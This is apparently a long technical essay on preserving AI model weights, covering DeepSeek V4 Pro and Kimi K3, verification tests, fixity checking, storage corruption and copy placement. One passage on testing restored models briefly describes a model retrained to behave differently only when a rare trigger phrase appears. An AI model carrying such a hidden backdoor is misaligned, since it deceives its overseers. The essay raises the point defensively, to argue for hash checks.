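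Documents can disappear while the weights stay online. An earlier list of V4 Pro's files on DeepSeek's page included a 4.48-megabyte file, the same size as the technical report, but a later list does not. Another user's copy still includes the report. Licences also vary between versions. The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute V4 Pro. Willison noted that Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial products to display the model's name. Kimi K3 has a new licence.

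### Running the model on later machines

DeepSeek's own documentation gives little help with hardware. One document lists the required hardware and software as "N/A" and refers the reader to Hugging Face. But hardware affects how much text the model can handle at once. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the limit is 1,048,576 tokens on eight of the company's B200 chips but only 86,016 on eight of the older H200s. Without that note, staff with the older chips might mistake a failure on a long document for a fault in the model.

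Precision determines which migrations are safe. V4 Pro stores its experts' weights as four-bit numbers and most others as eight-bit numbers. Converting four-bit numbers to eight bits need not lose information, since the larger format can represent every value in the smaller one. Converting to fewer bits loses information. The programmer known as antirez has converted V4 Flash to two-bit numbers so that it runs on a laptop. That version is useful to readers but can't replace the original. Low precision doesn't always mean that a copy has been reduced, however. NVIDIA reports that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with four-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards.

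Emulating the chips would be too slow for conversation but fast enough to check a few recorded answers. V4 Pro needs at least 98 billion arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each active weight. An emulator that performed a billion of these operations per second would take about a minute and a half per token, or about 14 hours for a 500-token answer.

Rewriting the inference software for new machines is more practical. When V4 came out, LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving program SGLang, had to build special support for its unusual design. With heavy help from AI, antirez wrote *ds4.c*, a small program that at first ran only V4 Flash. It has since added support for V4 Pro and a few other models, according to codekk's *ds4*. The project's GitHub notes describe checking the program against scores from DeepSeek's official software. A future programmer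 could do the same on new machines, but only if someone had recorded the official scores while the original software still worked. Reference outputs are therefore probably the most valuable thing an archive could add to DeepSeek's files.

### Why two runs can differ

V4 Pro normally gives varied answers to the same question because the software draws each token at random, favouring the more probable ones. An operator can set the software to always take the most probable token, but two runs of identical files may still produce different text.

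The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

The order of the additions changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chip divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main reason that hosted models give inconsistent answers. They sent a model 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different answers, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). When they used routines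 that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, though such routines are slower.

Most rounding differences are too small to change the text. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from a different word. Answers that diverge in the first sentence may have little in common by the end. Hardware or software updates can have the same effect, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns its customers about this.

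### Testing a restored model

Archivists use the term "significant properties" for the features of an object that must survive. For a letter, these might be the words but not the exact line breaks. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes an urgent need to define significant properties for AI. A reasonable choice for a language model is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, since these determine what it writes and how often.

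A custodian could test a restored copy of V4 Pro in this order:

1. Compare the hash of every file with the stored value. A single changed bit is a failure.
2. Run DeepSeek's four formatting tests and convert some sample texts to tokens. These results must also match exactly, because neither job involves rounding.
3. Run the reference prompts in the original container on the original type of chip, using routines that do not depend on the batch. With the model, software and device all fixed, outputs should be identical, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.
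4. On any other machine, give the model each recorded prompt and answer, and compare its probability for every token with the recorded one. Small differences are acceptable.
5. Run a set of longer tasks many times and compare the average scores with the original ones.

The fourth test keeps both runs on the text of the recorded answer, so the rest of the comparison is still valid if two almost equally likely tokens switch rank. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also measures variation in token probabilities instead of comparing finished texts.

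Before the original machines disappear, the custodian has to decide how much difference in the model's output to tolerate. Staff could run the unaltered model on several types of chip and record how much the output probabilities vary. They should then try some wrong models, such as a two-bit copy, to confirm that the test rejects them. The final V4 Pro would be another good wrong model to try, because it has almost the same structure as the preview but behaves very differently. On DeepSWE, a test of programming ability, it scored 62.7 and the preview scored 12.8, according to Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

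Output tests cannot prove that two models are the same. Someone could retrain a model to behave differently only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, and the test prompts would probably not include that phrase. Comparing hashes would reveal the change, but a legitimate conversion to a new file format also changes the hash. The custodian should keep the original weights and the conversion program so that anyone can repeat the conversion and check that it produces the same new files.

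### What the package leaves out

V4 Pro's files contain special markers from a larger service. These markers make the model output a search query, a conversation title, or a judgment on whether a question needs a web search. DeepSeek's internal search system uses a type of message that outside customers cannot send. An archive would have the markers but not the search system or the pages it found.

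The package also contains little information about how the model was made. An archivist writing as metaarchivist would include the training code, in *Algorithms, Archives, and the Layers We Usually Forget*. Companies rarely release enough to rebuild their models, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with a full account of its training data. A model can run without its training data, but a historian might need the data to explain why the model's output favours certain views.

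Models whose weights companies never release are harder still to study. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* gives the example of the model behind ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The public can no longer use it, so outside researchers cannot run new tests on it or check old claims about its biases. The essay argues that companies benefit from this lack of scrutiny. Johnson and Obradovich proposed in 2024 that companies run old models on request, at the user's expense, but the essay argues that companies probably wouldn't agree, and that they could turn away a journalist. Publishing old weights would be better for history, but might help competitors.

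*Preserving AI* (Wiegert, 2025) summarises a similar warning from Thomas Padilla that constant updates and secrecy could leave future scholars unable to understand how AI shaped society. These complaints are mainly about access, since a company may still have a model it no longer offers. A dark archive would not resolve them.

Published weights are worth saving because the models are part of the history of the period. In a separate essay, antirez argues for saving them because they hold a rough, compressed version of the web, including pages that have since vanished. That is a weak reason, because a reader cannot easily tell which parts of a model's output reproduce its training data and which are made up.

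The omissions are serious for historians, because a working V4 Pro would show what a model of 2026 could do, but not what people asked it or what they did with the answers. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that retired systems continue to affect how organisations work and make decisions, which the weights do not record. Custodians could cheaply fill some of the gap by keeping system prompts, tool descriptions, and conversations that users agree to donate.

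Preserving a model for the sake of its own interests requires deciding what has those interests. If it is the model's lasting preferences, these are mostly in the weights, and losing the search system would matter little. If it is the character that emerges in one long conversation, the package would not preserve it. Saving such a conversation is technically easy, because a language model's working state depends only on its weights and the text so far. A custodian could feed the full transcript back in and resume, apart from small rounding differences. The transcript would have to include any reasoning and tool results still in the model's context. The main obstacle is privacy, because the conversation also belongs to a person who may want it deleted. Given how uncertain the model's interests are, the user's wishes should normally come first.

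## Checking that the files have not changed

Before anyone relies on a revived model, the custodian has to show that its files are the ones the developer deposited. The routine for this, fixity checking, is the same for a large model as for a folder of letters:

1. Compute a hash of each file on arrival, and compare it with the depositor's own hash if there is one.
2. Store the hash in a register separate from the files, which few people and programs can alter.
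3. On a schedule, read every file again in full, recompute its hash and compare it with the register.
4. Log the date and result, even when nothing is wrong.
5. If a hash does not match, read the file again on another machine, in case the fault lies in the reading. If it still does not match, replace the file from a copy that passes its own check.
6. Hash the replacement once it is in place, and look for the cause of the damage.

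CERN follows most of this routine in its tape archive (CERN 2017). It asks physicists to compute checksums before they upload their data, stores the checksums apart from the tapes, and checks them whenever a file moves. Users read back only about a fifth of what CERN writes to tape, so it also checks the tapes nobody has asked for, usually on a different drive from the one that wrote them. Any error opens a ticket for an operator.

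### Hashes, trees and signatures

The simplest error-detecting codes, such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), are typically 32 or 64 bits long. They are quick to compute and catch nearly all accidental damage. A randomly damaged file has about a one-in-four-billion chance of keeping the same 32-bit code. But these codes do not protect against an attacker, who can alter a file and then adjust four other bytes to restore its original 32-bit CRC. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit value, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same value.

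*Checking Your Digital Content* (De Stefano, Fleischhauer and colleagues, 2014), written for the National Digital Stewardship Alliance, an American consortium of libraries, archives and other bodies, recommends SHA-256 where security matters, but adds that any check is much better than none. *A 21st Century Technical Infrastructure* (Tallman, 2021) considers a fast checksum sufficient when files move within a trusted system. CERN uses one called Adler-32, which is reasonable for particle-collision data because few people would want to forge it. More people would want to tamper with the weights of a powerful model, so those need a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

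A single hash for a whole file shows that something changed, but not where. A Merkle tree can locate the change. It is built by hashing the file in blocks, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until one value, the root, remains. Damage to any block changes the root and every hash between the two. One of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 13.9-gigabyte weight files would divide into about 13,900 one-megabyte blocks. If the root did not match, a program could follow the mismatched hashes down the tree and reach a single bad block in 14 steps. The custodian could then fetch one megabyte from another copy instead of 13.9 gigabytes. The tree takes less than a megabyte, and only the root has to be in the secure register, because anyone can check the rest of the tree against it.

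Barsness, Collie and colleagues (2018), in *2017 Fixity Survey Report*, found that only eight of 72 archives hashed parts of files, all for audio or video. Model weight files are also large and would benefit from this as much as long videos do.

A hash also cannot show who made a file. For that, the developer can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list, so one signature covers the weights, the tokenizer and the settings.

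A signature shows only that someone with the key approved those files. The files may have been damaged before signing, or a thief may have stolen the key. An archive must also keep the public key, with evidence that it belonged to the developer. Signature methods can fail within an archive's lifetime. This concern has become more pressing since Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some widely used cryptography in December 2026. The archive should therefore verify each signature on arrival and keep a dated record of the result, which will still be useful if signatures can later be forged.

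### How often stored files go bad

In 2007 CERN ran a test program on about 3,500 of its computers. The program wrote a known pattern of bits to a two-gigabyte file, read it back and raised an alarm if anything differed. Kelemen (2007) reported in *Silent Corruptions* about 1,000 incidents on some 170 machines, with two to five new ones each day. Some were transient, which is a good reason to read a file twice before replacing it. Others affected much more than a single bit, with stretches of 64 kilobytes holding old data from an earlier round of the test or from elsewhere on the disk.

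Another CERN paper from that year, summarised by StorageMojo (2007), attributed 80% of the disk errors to such stretches. The cause was a bug in the drives' built-in software that appeared with one make of controller, and CERN had to update 3,000 drives. The researchers also checked 33,700 user files, totalling 8.7 terabytes, and found 22 damaged. At that rate, a stored copy of Kimi K3 would have about four damaged places. Drives without that bug should have fewer errors, but CERN discovered the bug only because it was checking for errors.

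The largest study, *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* by Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, covers 1.53 million drives in storage systems made by Network Appliance, now NetApp, over 41 months from January 2004. These systems kept a checksum with every four-kilobyte block and reread their disks about every two weeks, a process called scrubbing. The study found about 400,000 checksum mismatches, all on 3,855 drives. Mismatches occurred on 0.86% of the cheaper drives and 0.065% of the expensive ones. Half of the affected drives had three mismatches or fewer, but one had 33,000.

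Scrubbing found 49% of the mismatches on the cheaper drives and 73% on the expensive ones, and many of these might otherwise have gone unnoticed. About 8% were found only while a system was rebuilding a failed disk from the others, when the data needed for a repair may already be gone. The errors were not independent. Disks in the same system tended to develop them together, and drives of one model developed them at the same block numbers in unrelated systems, which suggests a design fault.

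Processors can also corrupt data. Meta (2022) tests its data centres for chips that miscalculate without reporting an error. Tests run alongside normal work found 70% of the corruptions within 15 days, while tests on machines taken out of service could take six months to find as many. Only the slower method found the other 30%. In an archive, a faulty chip could corrupt a file while copying it, or compute the wrong hash for an intact file. A wrong hash is harmless if staff repeat the check on another machine before they replace anything.

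### How often to check

Reading and hashing one terabyte at 500 megabytes per second takes about 33 minutes. Kimi K3 would take 52 minutes. If a custodian checks every 100 days and damage is equally likely on any day, damage will go unnoticed for 50 days on average. During that time the good copies may fail too, or a backup program may overwrite them with the bad one. Monthly checks would cut the average to about 15 days but require a little over three times as much reading, which is manageable for a few models.

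Checking every file regularly is much harder for a large archive. CERN held 185 petabytes in 2017, and reading all of it every 100 days, at 500 megabytes per second per drive, would have kept about 43 tape drives busy continuously, out of around 90 that CERN had for all its work. CERN therefore reads a tape in full when the tape fills up, and again if nobody has mounted it for a long time. It also runs a lighter check after each writing session, or if 60 days pass without a scan. This check covers the first and last ten files and ten others chosen at random, and takes two or three minutes.

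Checking a random sample of files usually detects a tape that is failing throughout, but is likely to miss isolated damage. If one file in 1,500 were bad, as in CERN's 2007 test, a random sample of thirty would include a bad one about 2% of the time. Sampling is therefore a poor choice for model weights, since a model needs all its files.

Most archives say they check their files for changes, though fewer do so regularly. In an early survey of NDSA members (Library of Congress, 2012), 49 of 56 organisations did some checking, but only 24 had a fixed schedule and 18 relied on samples. By 2017, 55 of the 74 archives that used hashes or similar information told Barsness and colleagues that they regularly checked everything. In the next survey, 96% of 116 respondents used such information at all (NDSA, 2021), and in the latest, 94% of 89 did (NDSA, 2026). These surveys probably overstate how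 common checking is, because an archive that does no checking has little reason to respond. They also provide little information about most of the world. *Changing Practices in Fixity* (Krabbenhoeft, Kussmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2021, 72 responses came from the United States and 23 from the United Kingdom.

About a quarter of respondents to the last two surveys had never seen a check fail. Their storage may be very good, or they may not check enough to find the damage. In 2021 another 11% saw failures several times a year. Interrupted network transfers were the most common cause, which is a reason to check every file straight after a transfer, as 51 of 74 archives did in 2017.

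### What a wrong bit does to a model

Developers often store weights in the bfloat16 format, which uses sixteen bits per number: one for the sign, eight for an exponent e and seven for a fraction f. Apart from a few special cases, the value is 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + f/128), with a plus or minus sign. For 0.5, e is 126 and f is 0. The effect of flipping one bit depends on which bit flips.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
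|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.504 |

A language model adds up the contributions of thousands of weights at a time, so changing one weight from 0.5 to 0.504 has little effect on the total. But a weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ dominates its sum and can push the result past the largest number the format can hold. Later steps then turn the overflow into "not a number", an error value that spreads through the rest of the calculation, and the model produces nonsense.

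Nearly all the weights in a language model are smaller than 2. Flipping the highest exponent bit of such a weight typically multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, while flipping any of the other fifteen bits leaves it below 2. So about one random flip in sixteen could ruin the model, and most of the rest would have no visible effect.

Four-bit weights are less fragile than bfloat16 weights. In MXFP4, a common four-bit format, no stored number can exceed 6, but each group of 32 numbers shares an eight-bit scale that multiplies them all. Flipping the scale's highest bit would be ruinous, but that is only one bit in every 136, so a random flip is much less likely to do serious harm.

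Damage that ruins the model's output may still take a while to appear. V4 Pro uses six of a layer's 384 experts for each token, so an average expert handles one token in 64. A short test might never use a damaged expert, and a longer conversation would break down partway through.

The faults that CERN found would affect many weights at once, since a 64-kilobyte stretch holds 32,768 bfloat16 weights. If unrelated data replaced them, many would probably become enormous and the model would fail immediately. But if the data came from another part of the same model, every number would look plausible and the model might run slightly worse without anyone noticing, so only a hash check would reliably detect the fault.

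A custodian with a good copy should replace a damaged file even if the damage seems harmless. If no good copy survives, the model may still be usable despite one bad bit. Staff could use the Merkle tree to find the damaged block, set any absurdly large weight to zero and record the change. The model would probably behave almost as before, although nobody could prove that its behaviour was unchanged.

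### How checking goes wrong

Many archives store hashes beside the files. This is convenient when the two move together, but anyone who can overwrite a file can usually overwrite its hash as well. APTrust, a consortium that preserves digital collections for American universities, attaches hashes to its files but treats a separate database as authoritative. A checksum stored beside the data can also miss accidental errors. On 365 of the NetApp drives, the disk had lost a block or written it in the wrong place. An old block left behind still matches its old checksum, so the systems caught the error only by checking which file each block belonged to.

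If a hash is computed after a file has been damaged, later checks against that hash will not detect the damage. Archives can avoid this by getting the hash from whoever made the file, but 27% of the archives in the 2017 survey did not collect depositors' hashes, and respondents said that donors rarely supplied them. An AI company should hash its weights as soon as training ends and send the hashes separately from the files. Running the reference prompts when the files arrive would also reveal any serious damage that occurred before the company computed its hashes.

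Failed checks often reveal staff mistakes. When the University of Illinois checked 19 million files in cloud storage, 1,600 failed. Rimkus (2025), in *File Fixity in the Cloud*, traced all of these failures to the library's procedure for updating checksums after it replaced files, rather than to the storage. In 2015 APTrust accidentally deleted the current versions of some files while clearing out duplicates, and a scheduled check revealed the mistake a few weeks later. APTrust now requires depositors to approve every deletion.

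Hash functions can also become insecure. In 2017, 58 of 71 archives used MD5 and 28 used SHA-1, and researchers can now construct two different files with the same hash under either function. In practical attacks, the attacker has to prepare both files, so a dishonest depositor is a likelier risk than the one APTrust warns about, an attacker who crafts a bad file to match the MD5 of a good one. A company could prepare two versions of a model with the same MD5, deposit one, and later insist that it had deposited the other. SHA-256 prevents this. An archive with old MD5 values should add SHA-256 now, while the old values are still good evidence that the files are the originals. APTrust computes both hashes in a single reading of each file.

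Cloud companies check their own disks and repair bad blocks from other copies. But APTrust points out that these checks assure customers only that they will get back whatever they last stored. If a faulty program overwrites a file, the company will preserve the wrong version. According to the Digital Preservation Coalition's *Check your copies*, the basic checks produce no reports, so customers may not hear about them. APTrust's storage criteria now require providers to check files periodically and report the results. A custodian should still run its own checks, because a provider that has lost a file has a reason not to report it.

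The 2017 survey report repeats a warning that monthly checks could quickly wear out tapes. But at CERN, which retires cartridges after 5,000 mounts, a quarter of their typical lifespan, only three or four a year reach that limit. A cartridge mounted once a month would take about 400 years to reach it, although reading a whole tape causes more wear than reading a few files.

The cost depends mostly on how an archive runs the checks. Illinois estimated that checking its 19 million files would cost $25,000 or $30,000 with two services that charge for computing time, and about $1,700 with its own program on a rented server. That program checks 300,000 files a day, so a full pass takes about two months. The library now checks new files twice within two years and continuously samples the rest. APTrust reads almost 200 terabytes every 90 days for less than $30 a month, or about 45 cents per terabyte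 per pass. At that rate, checking Kimi K3 once would cost less than a dollar. APTrust does not check another 130 terabytes that it keeps only in Glacier, Amazon's low-cost storage for files that customers rarely need. That may be a sensible way to save money on a large collection, but a custodian of a few models should keep at least one copy where it can afford to read every byte.

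## Deciding how many copies to keep and where

Detecting damage helps only if the custodian has an intact copy to repair from. The chance of losing every copy depends on how many there are, how quickly damaged ones are repaired, and whether a single cause can damage several copies at once.

### The standard estimate

Suppose a custodian keeps three copies of a model and each fails at a rate of L per year. Staff restore each failed copy separately after a mean time of T years, which includes the time before anyone notices the failure. If failures are independent, the custodian loses the model in three steps:

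1. One of the three copies fails. This happens 3L times a year.
2. A second copy fails before staff have restored the first. Two copies are at risk for a time T, so the chance is about 2LT.
3. The last copy fails before staff have restored either of the others. With two restorations under way, the first finishes after T/2 on average, so the chance is about LT/2.

Multiplying these gives 3L × 2LT × LT/2 = 3L³T² total losses per year. The same reasoning for n copies gives nLⁿTⁿ⁻¹. Both formulas are approximations that work only if staff usually restore a copy long before the next one fails.

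For illustration, if L is 0.05, so that each copy fails once in 20 years on average, and T is 0.25 (three months), the chance of total loss is about 2.3 in 100,000 a year. A shared cause that destroys every copy once in 1,000 years, such as a faulty program that all the machines run, adds 100 in 100,000 a year, about 43 times the risk from independent failures. The next table extends these figures to other numbers of copies.

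| Copies | Total losses per 100,000 years, independent failures only | With the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 225 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 102.3 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 100.04 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 100.0006 |

A fourth copy cuts the risk from independent failures by a factor of 60 but the total risk by only about 2%. Making the shared cause half as likely would cut the total risk nearly in half. A custodian that has three or four copies should therefore focus on making them more independent.

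Many shared causes take time to destroy every copy. A bad batch of disks fails over months, and a bug spreads as each site updates its software, so a custodian who notices the first failure within a week may save the other copies. Fast detection cannot help against an event that destroys every copy at once. Without any checks, extra copies give little long-term protection. At the same failure rate, three copies that nobody checks or repairs have a 77% chance of all failing within 50 years, even with no shared cause. If the custodian repairs each copy three months after it fails, the chance is about 0.1%.

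### Evidence from models and simulations

In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (2006), Baker, Shah and colleagues used a similar model for two mirrored disks. They separated visible faults, which staff notice at once, from latent faults, which stay hidden until someone reads the data. They assumed that visible faults occurred every 1.4 million hours on average and that latent faults were five times as common. If nobody looked for latent faults, the pair had a 79% chance of losing data within 50 years. Checking three times a year reduced that chance to 0.8%.

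They then allowed for correlated failure with a factor, α, that shortens the expected time to the next fault once one has occurred. With α at 0.1, the 50-year risk rose from 0.8% to 7.8%. They estimated that α could lie anywhere between 1 (full independence) and about two in a million. That range is too wide for the model to predict how long an archive will last, but the model is still useful for comparing designs.

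For three copies, their formula gives a loss rate of L³T²/α². It leaves out the factor of 3 because it counts only failures that begin with one particular copy, but this matters little when α is so uncertain. In the illustration above, an α of 0.1 would multiply the risk from independent failures by 100, to about 2.3 in 1,000 a year. If α were 0.0125, the first failure would cut the expected life of each remaining copy from 20 years to three months. Staff would then lose copies about as fast as they could replace them, and further copies would add very little protection.

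*Correlated Failures* (2021) summarises a later study in which Shujie Han and colleagues measured correlation directly among nearly a million solid-state drives at the Chinese company Alibaba. About 13% of failures came in groups within one machine and 18% in groups within one rack, some less than a minute apart. The researchers used these records to simulate a data centre, which had a 59.9% chance of losing some data with two copies of everything and a 10.1% chance with three. When they made the failures independent, three copies lost nothing. These copies were all in one data centre, so the figures are too pessimistic for copies in different countries, but they show that a calculation that assumes independence can greatly understate the risk of loss.

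Altman and Landau (2019), in *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*, ran hundreds of thousands of simulations of a document collection exposed to disk errors, periods of bad conditions such as a failed cooling system, the closure of a storage provider, and shocks such as wars or recessions that hit several providers. Against disk errors, three copies checked every year did better than five unchecked copies. With five copies checked every year, the collection survived a century with little or no loss.

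Provider closures were harder to survive. Five copies with yearly checks were enough only if the providers' half-life was at least eight to ten years, and research on company lifespans suggests that firms' half-life is a decade at most. Checking a quarter of the collection every three months, which meant contacting every provider four times a year, greatly improved the odds. When shocks frequently removed two providers at once, neither five nor seven copies were enough with quarterly checks, but weekly checks helped a lot. When shocks removed three, even nine copies with monthly checks could fail, while eight with weekly checks might survive.

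Weekly checks of this kind take little work, because a provider that has closed has lost the whole collection, and the custodian can find this out by requesting a few files. Altman and Landau recommend keeping five to seven copies with varied providers and checking a different fiftieth of the collection each week. They chose very harsh conditions for some of the simulations, so a custodian should not treat eight copies as a standard requirement.

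No experiment can determine the right number of copies. Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, asked what it would take to keep a petabyte for a century with an even chance that no bit changes. Each bit would need a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. CERN's tests of its own storage implied a half-life of only about 200 million years. Proving that a system met the required standard would mean monitoring a thousand petabytes for a year to detect a handful of changed bits, using a checking program that almost never made errors.

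A single model is a much easier case. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need a bit half-life about 90,000 times the age of the universe. If a system barely met that standard, a year-long test on ten petabytes would find about 44 changed bits, enough to measure. But the test would not measure the risk of bankruptcies, wars or staff mistakes, which are the harder part of the problem. Rosenthal cites a study of printed journals in which libraries needed from 3 to 31 copies, depending on the assumed loss rate and how much risk they would accept.

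### Six kinds of independence

The most obvious requirement is to keep copies in separate places. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 858 terabytes of work files from a system used by 125,000 officials. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that the system had no backups, allegedly because it was too big.

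A second copy in a nearby building may not be far enough away. Amazon groups its data centres into zones that are supposed to back one another up, but on 1 March 2026 drone strikes knocked out two of the three zones in its United Arab Emirates region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Baker and colleagues describe how the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a New York data centre. Its systems switched to a duplicate centre across the river, but staff could not reach it in the chaos, and it eventually stopped too.

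Hardware should come from different makers or at least different batches. The storage company Backblaze had more than 1,100 Seagate three-terabyte drives that failed at a rate of 40% a year. According to the Internet Archive's *20,000 Hard Drives on a Mission* (2016), the Archive had lost both disks of a mirrored pair only when it was using troublesome three-terabyte drives. An archive that buys its disks over several years gets some of this variety anyway.

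Two sites can have different machines and still run the same faulty software. In 2007, for example, CERN had to update 3,000 drives because of one bug. Running different software at each site costs more in training and maintenance, so many archives do not do it.

Archives need to limit how many copies each administrator can reach. At the San Diego Supercomputer Center, staff mistakes reportedly caused three-quarters of data losses over 20 years. LOCKSS warns that copies in many places can still be lost together if one person, organisation or program controls them all. The British Library planned its digital archive so that no administrator could affect more than one copy. Baker and colleagues think this probably works better than requiring two people to approve each dangerous action, because in a crisis both may make the same mistake. CLOCKSS gives only the host library's staff administrative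 access to each machine, but acknowledges that its central control of the network remains a weakness.

A court order can apply to every copy in the court's jurisdiction, however far apart the copies are. The publishers' suit against the Internet Archive was about lending scanned books, but an order to delete the scans could have covered every copy in the United States. Copies in other countries are safer, but a court may order an organisation to delete files it controls abroad, so they are safer still if a separate legal body holds each one.

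Copies that depend on one funder can all disappear after one budget decision. Baker and colleagues describe a large technology company that closed a research lab, copied its projects to tape and sent the tapes to another lab. Few people knew about the tapes, and nobody had documented their contents. When researchers later wanted some of the data, nobody could tell which tape it was on. A separately funded copy would probably have had its own catalogue and someone responsible for it.

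### What "eleven nines" means

Storage companies often advertise 99.999999999% durability, known as eleven nines. This usually means a stored file has about a one in 100 billion chance of being lost in a year. Most vendors don't explain how they calculate the figure, but Backblaze published its method.

Backblaze divides each file into 20 pieces on different drives and can rebuild it from any 17, so it loses the file only if four of those drives fail before staff can replace the first. It estimated the chance of this from a yearly failure rate of 0.41% per drive and a replacement time of six and a half days. The failure rate is half the measured one because Backblaze assumed that a recovery firm could save half of the failed drives. Treating the failures as independent, it calculated a chance of about 1.9 in 10 trillion that four of the 20 drives would fail in a given six-and-a-half-day period,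 or about one in 100 billion over the 56 such periods in a year.

The calculation covers only drive failures and ignores correlation between them. It is also easy to misread. Eleven nines means an annual loss rate of one in 100 billion per file, so the expected loss from a million files over ten million years is about a hundred files, whereas Backblaze's illustration gives one.

Backblaze itself argues that the last few nines of durability do not matter. It estimates that a customer has a more than one-in-a-million chance of losing everything because a card expires, the warnings go to a spam folder, and the company deletes the account under its normal rules. That is at least 100,000 times the calculated risk from drive failures. James Cowling, who designed Dropbox's storage system, calls such durability figures meaningless because competent providers lose data through bugs and staff mistakes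 rather than disk failures. He advises customers never to overwrite a file and to wait a week before deleting anything.

*What Does Data "Durability" Mean* (2018) shows that adding nines to a durability figure does little to prevent data loss. If hardware causes a third of all losses, making it a thousand times more reliable would reduce total losses by only a third. The essay also notes that Amazon and Backblaze both quoted eleven nines, although Amazon's main service spread data over three data centres and Backblaze's did not. Customers therefore cannot use the figure to judge which service would survive a fire. A custodian would learn more by asking where the copies are, who can delete them, and what happens when a bill goes unpaid.

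### The Internet Archive's change of design

For many years the Internet Archive has kept each item on two disks in separate machines, usually in separate data centres. Each disk has a twin in the same slot of a matching machine, so a small team can keep track of 20,000 disks. The Archive chose this arrangement partly because any disk that survives a catastrophe still has readable files, whereas systems that spread files across many disks can lose everything if too many fail. When the Archive once lost both disks of a pair, it still recovered more than 80% of their content.

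The Archive replaced 2,453 of its roughly 20,000 disks in 2015. If all of them had failed outright and each replacement had taken three days to fill, two or three pairs would have lost both disks that year, according to the formula for two copies, 2L²T. The Archive had lost both disks of a pair only once in its history, probably because staff replace disks at the first signs of trouble, when most are still readable.

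Larger disks make this design riskier because they take longer to copy. In 2016, filling a new eight-terabyte disk took more than eight hours at full speed and could take several days in practice. *Internet Archive Storage* (2021) explains that the surviving disk is under heavy load during that time, which makes it more likely to fail.

The Archive is therefore moving to pools that combine all the disks in a server. The pools use ZFS, a file system that stores extra data so the server can rebuild a failed disk's contents from the other disks. Edwards (2025) reported that more than 30 petabytes had moved to the new system, and the conversion was still under way in 2026. Staff have less manual work after a disk failure, and the same buildings can hold much more content.

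In return, the Archive gives up some simplicity. A single disk from a pool is no longer readable by itself, and if too many disks in a pool fail, the whole server's contents are lost. Edwards says the new design relies on remote mirrors for redundancy and recovery. Restoring a server with 36 disks of 16 terabytes each could mean copying up to 576 terabytes, which would take more than five days over a ten-gigabit connection.

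The remote mirrors also reduce some of the risks of losing several copies at once, but not all. A copy in Canada is safer from a Californian earthquake than one across San Francisco Bay, and a Canadian organisation holds it. But the remote sites also use ZFS, so a serious ZFS bug could affect both local and remote copies. A mirror may also reproduce a mistaken deletion, and in 2016 the Archive did not make regular backups to guard against that. Edwards expected the Canadian site to have a complete copy by the end of 2025 but did not confirm in his 2026 presentation that it does.

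Rosenthal's *Internet Archive's Storage* (2026) argues that the Archive is right to accept a small risk of loss. Its collection is only a sample of the web, and many more pages are missing because nobody collected them than because a disk failed. Spending money on slightly safer storage would save fewer pages than spending it on collecting. That reasoning does not apply to a model's weights, because losing one large file could make the whole model unusable and no later crawl could replace it.

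### A placement plan for one model

DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up about 0.9 terabytes, and the software and documents add little, so storage is a small part of the cost of preserving the model. Five copies are a reasonable choice, because if one event destroyed two, three would remain while the custodians arranged replacements. The countries and organisations in this plan are only examples.

| Copy | Country | Storage | Who runs it | Who pays |
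|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switzerland | Hard disks with ZFS | The lead archive | Its endowment |
| 2 | Canada | Hard disks from another maker, with a different file system | A university library | The university |
| 3 | Japan | Commercial cloud storage | A research institute | A foundation, several years in advance |
| 4 | Australia | Tape, kept off any network | A national library | The government |
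| 5 | United States | Solid-state drives | A non-profit archive | Donors |

The lead archive should test the package offline before anyone makes these copies, since any software library left out of it would be missing from all five. Each custodian should control its own passwords and deletions, so that the lead archive can request changes to the other custodians' copies but cannot make them. A 90-day delay before any deletion would give the other custodians time to object.

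Custodians should also disclose which companies they use. If the Canadian library moved its copy to the same cloud provider as the Japanese institute, the plan would lose much of its protection without anyone noticing. Altman and Landau want storage services to disclose this in a way that customers can verify. The custodians should review these disclosures every year, since companies merge and libraries change suppliers.

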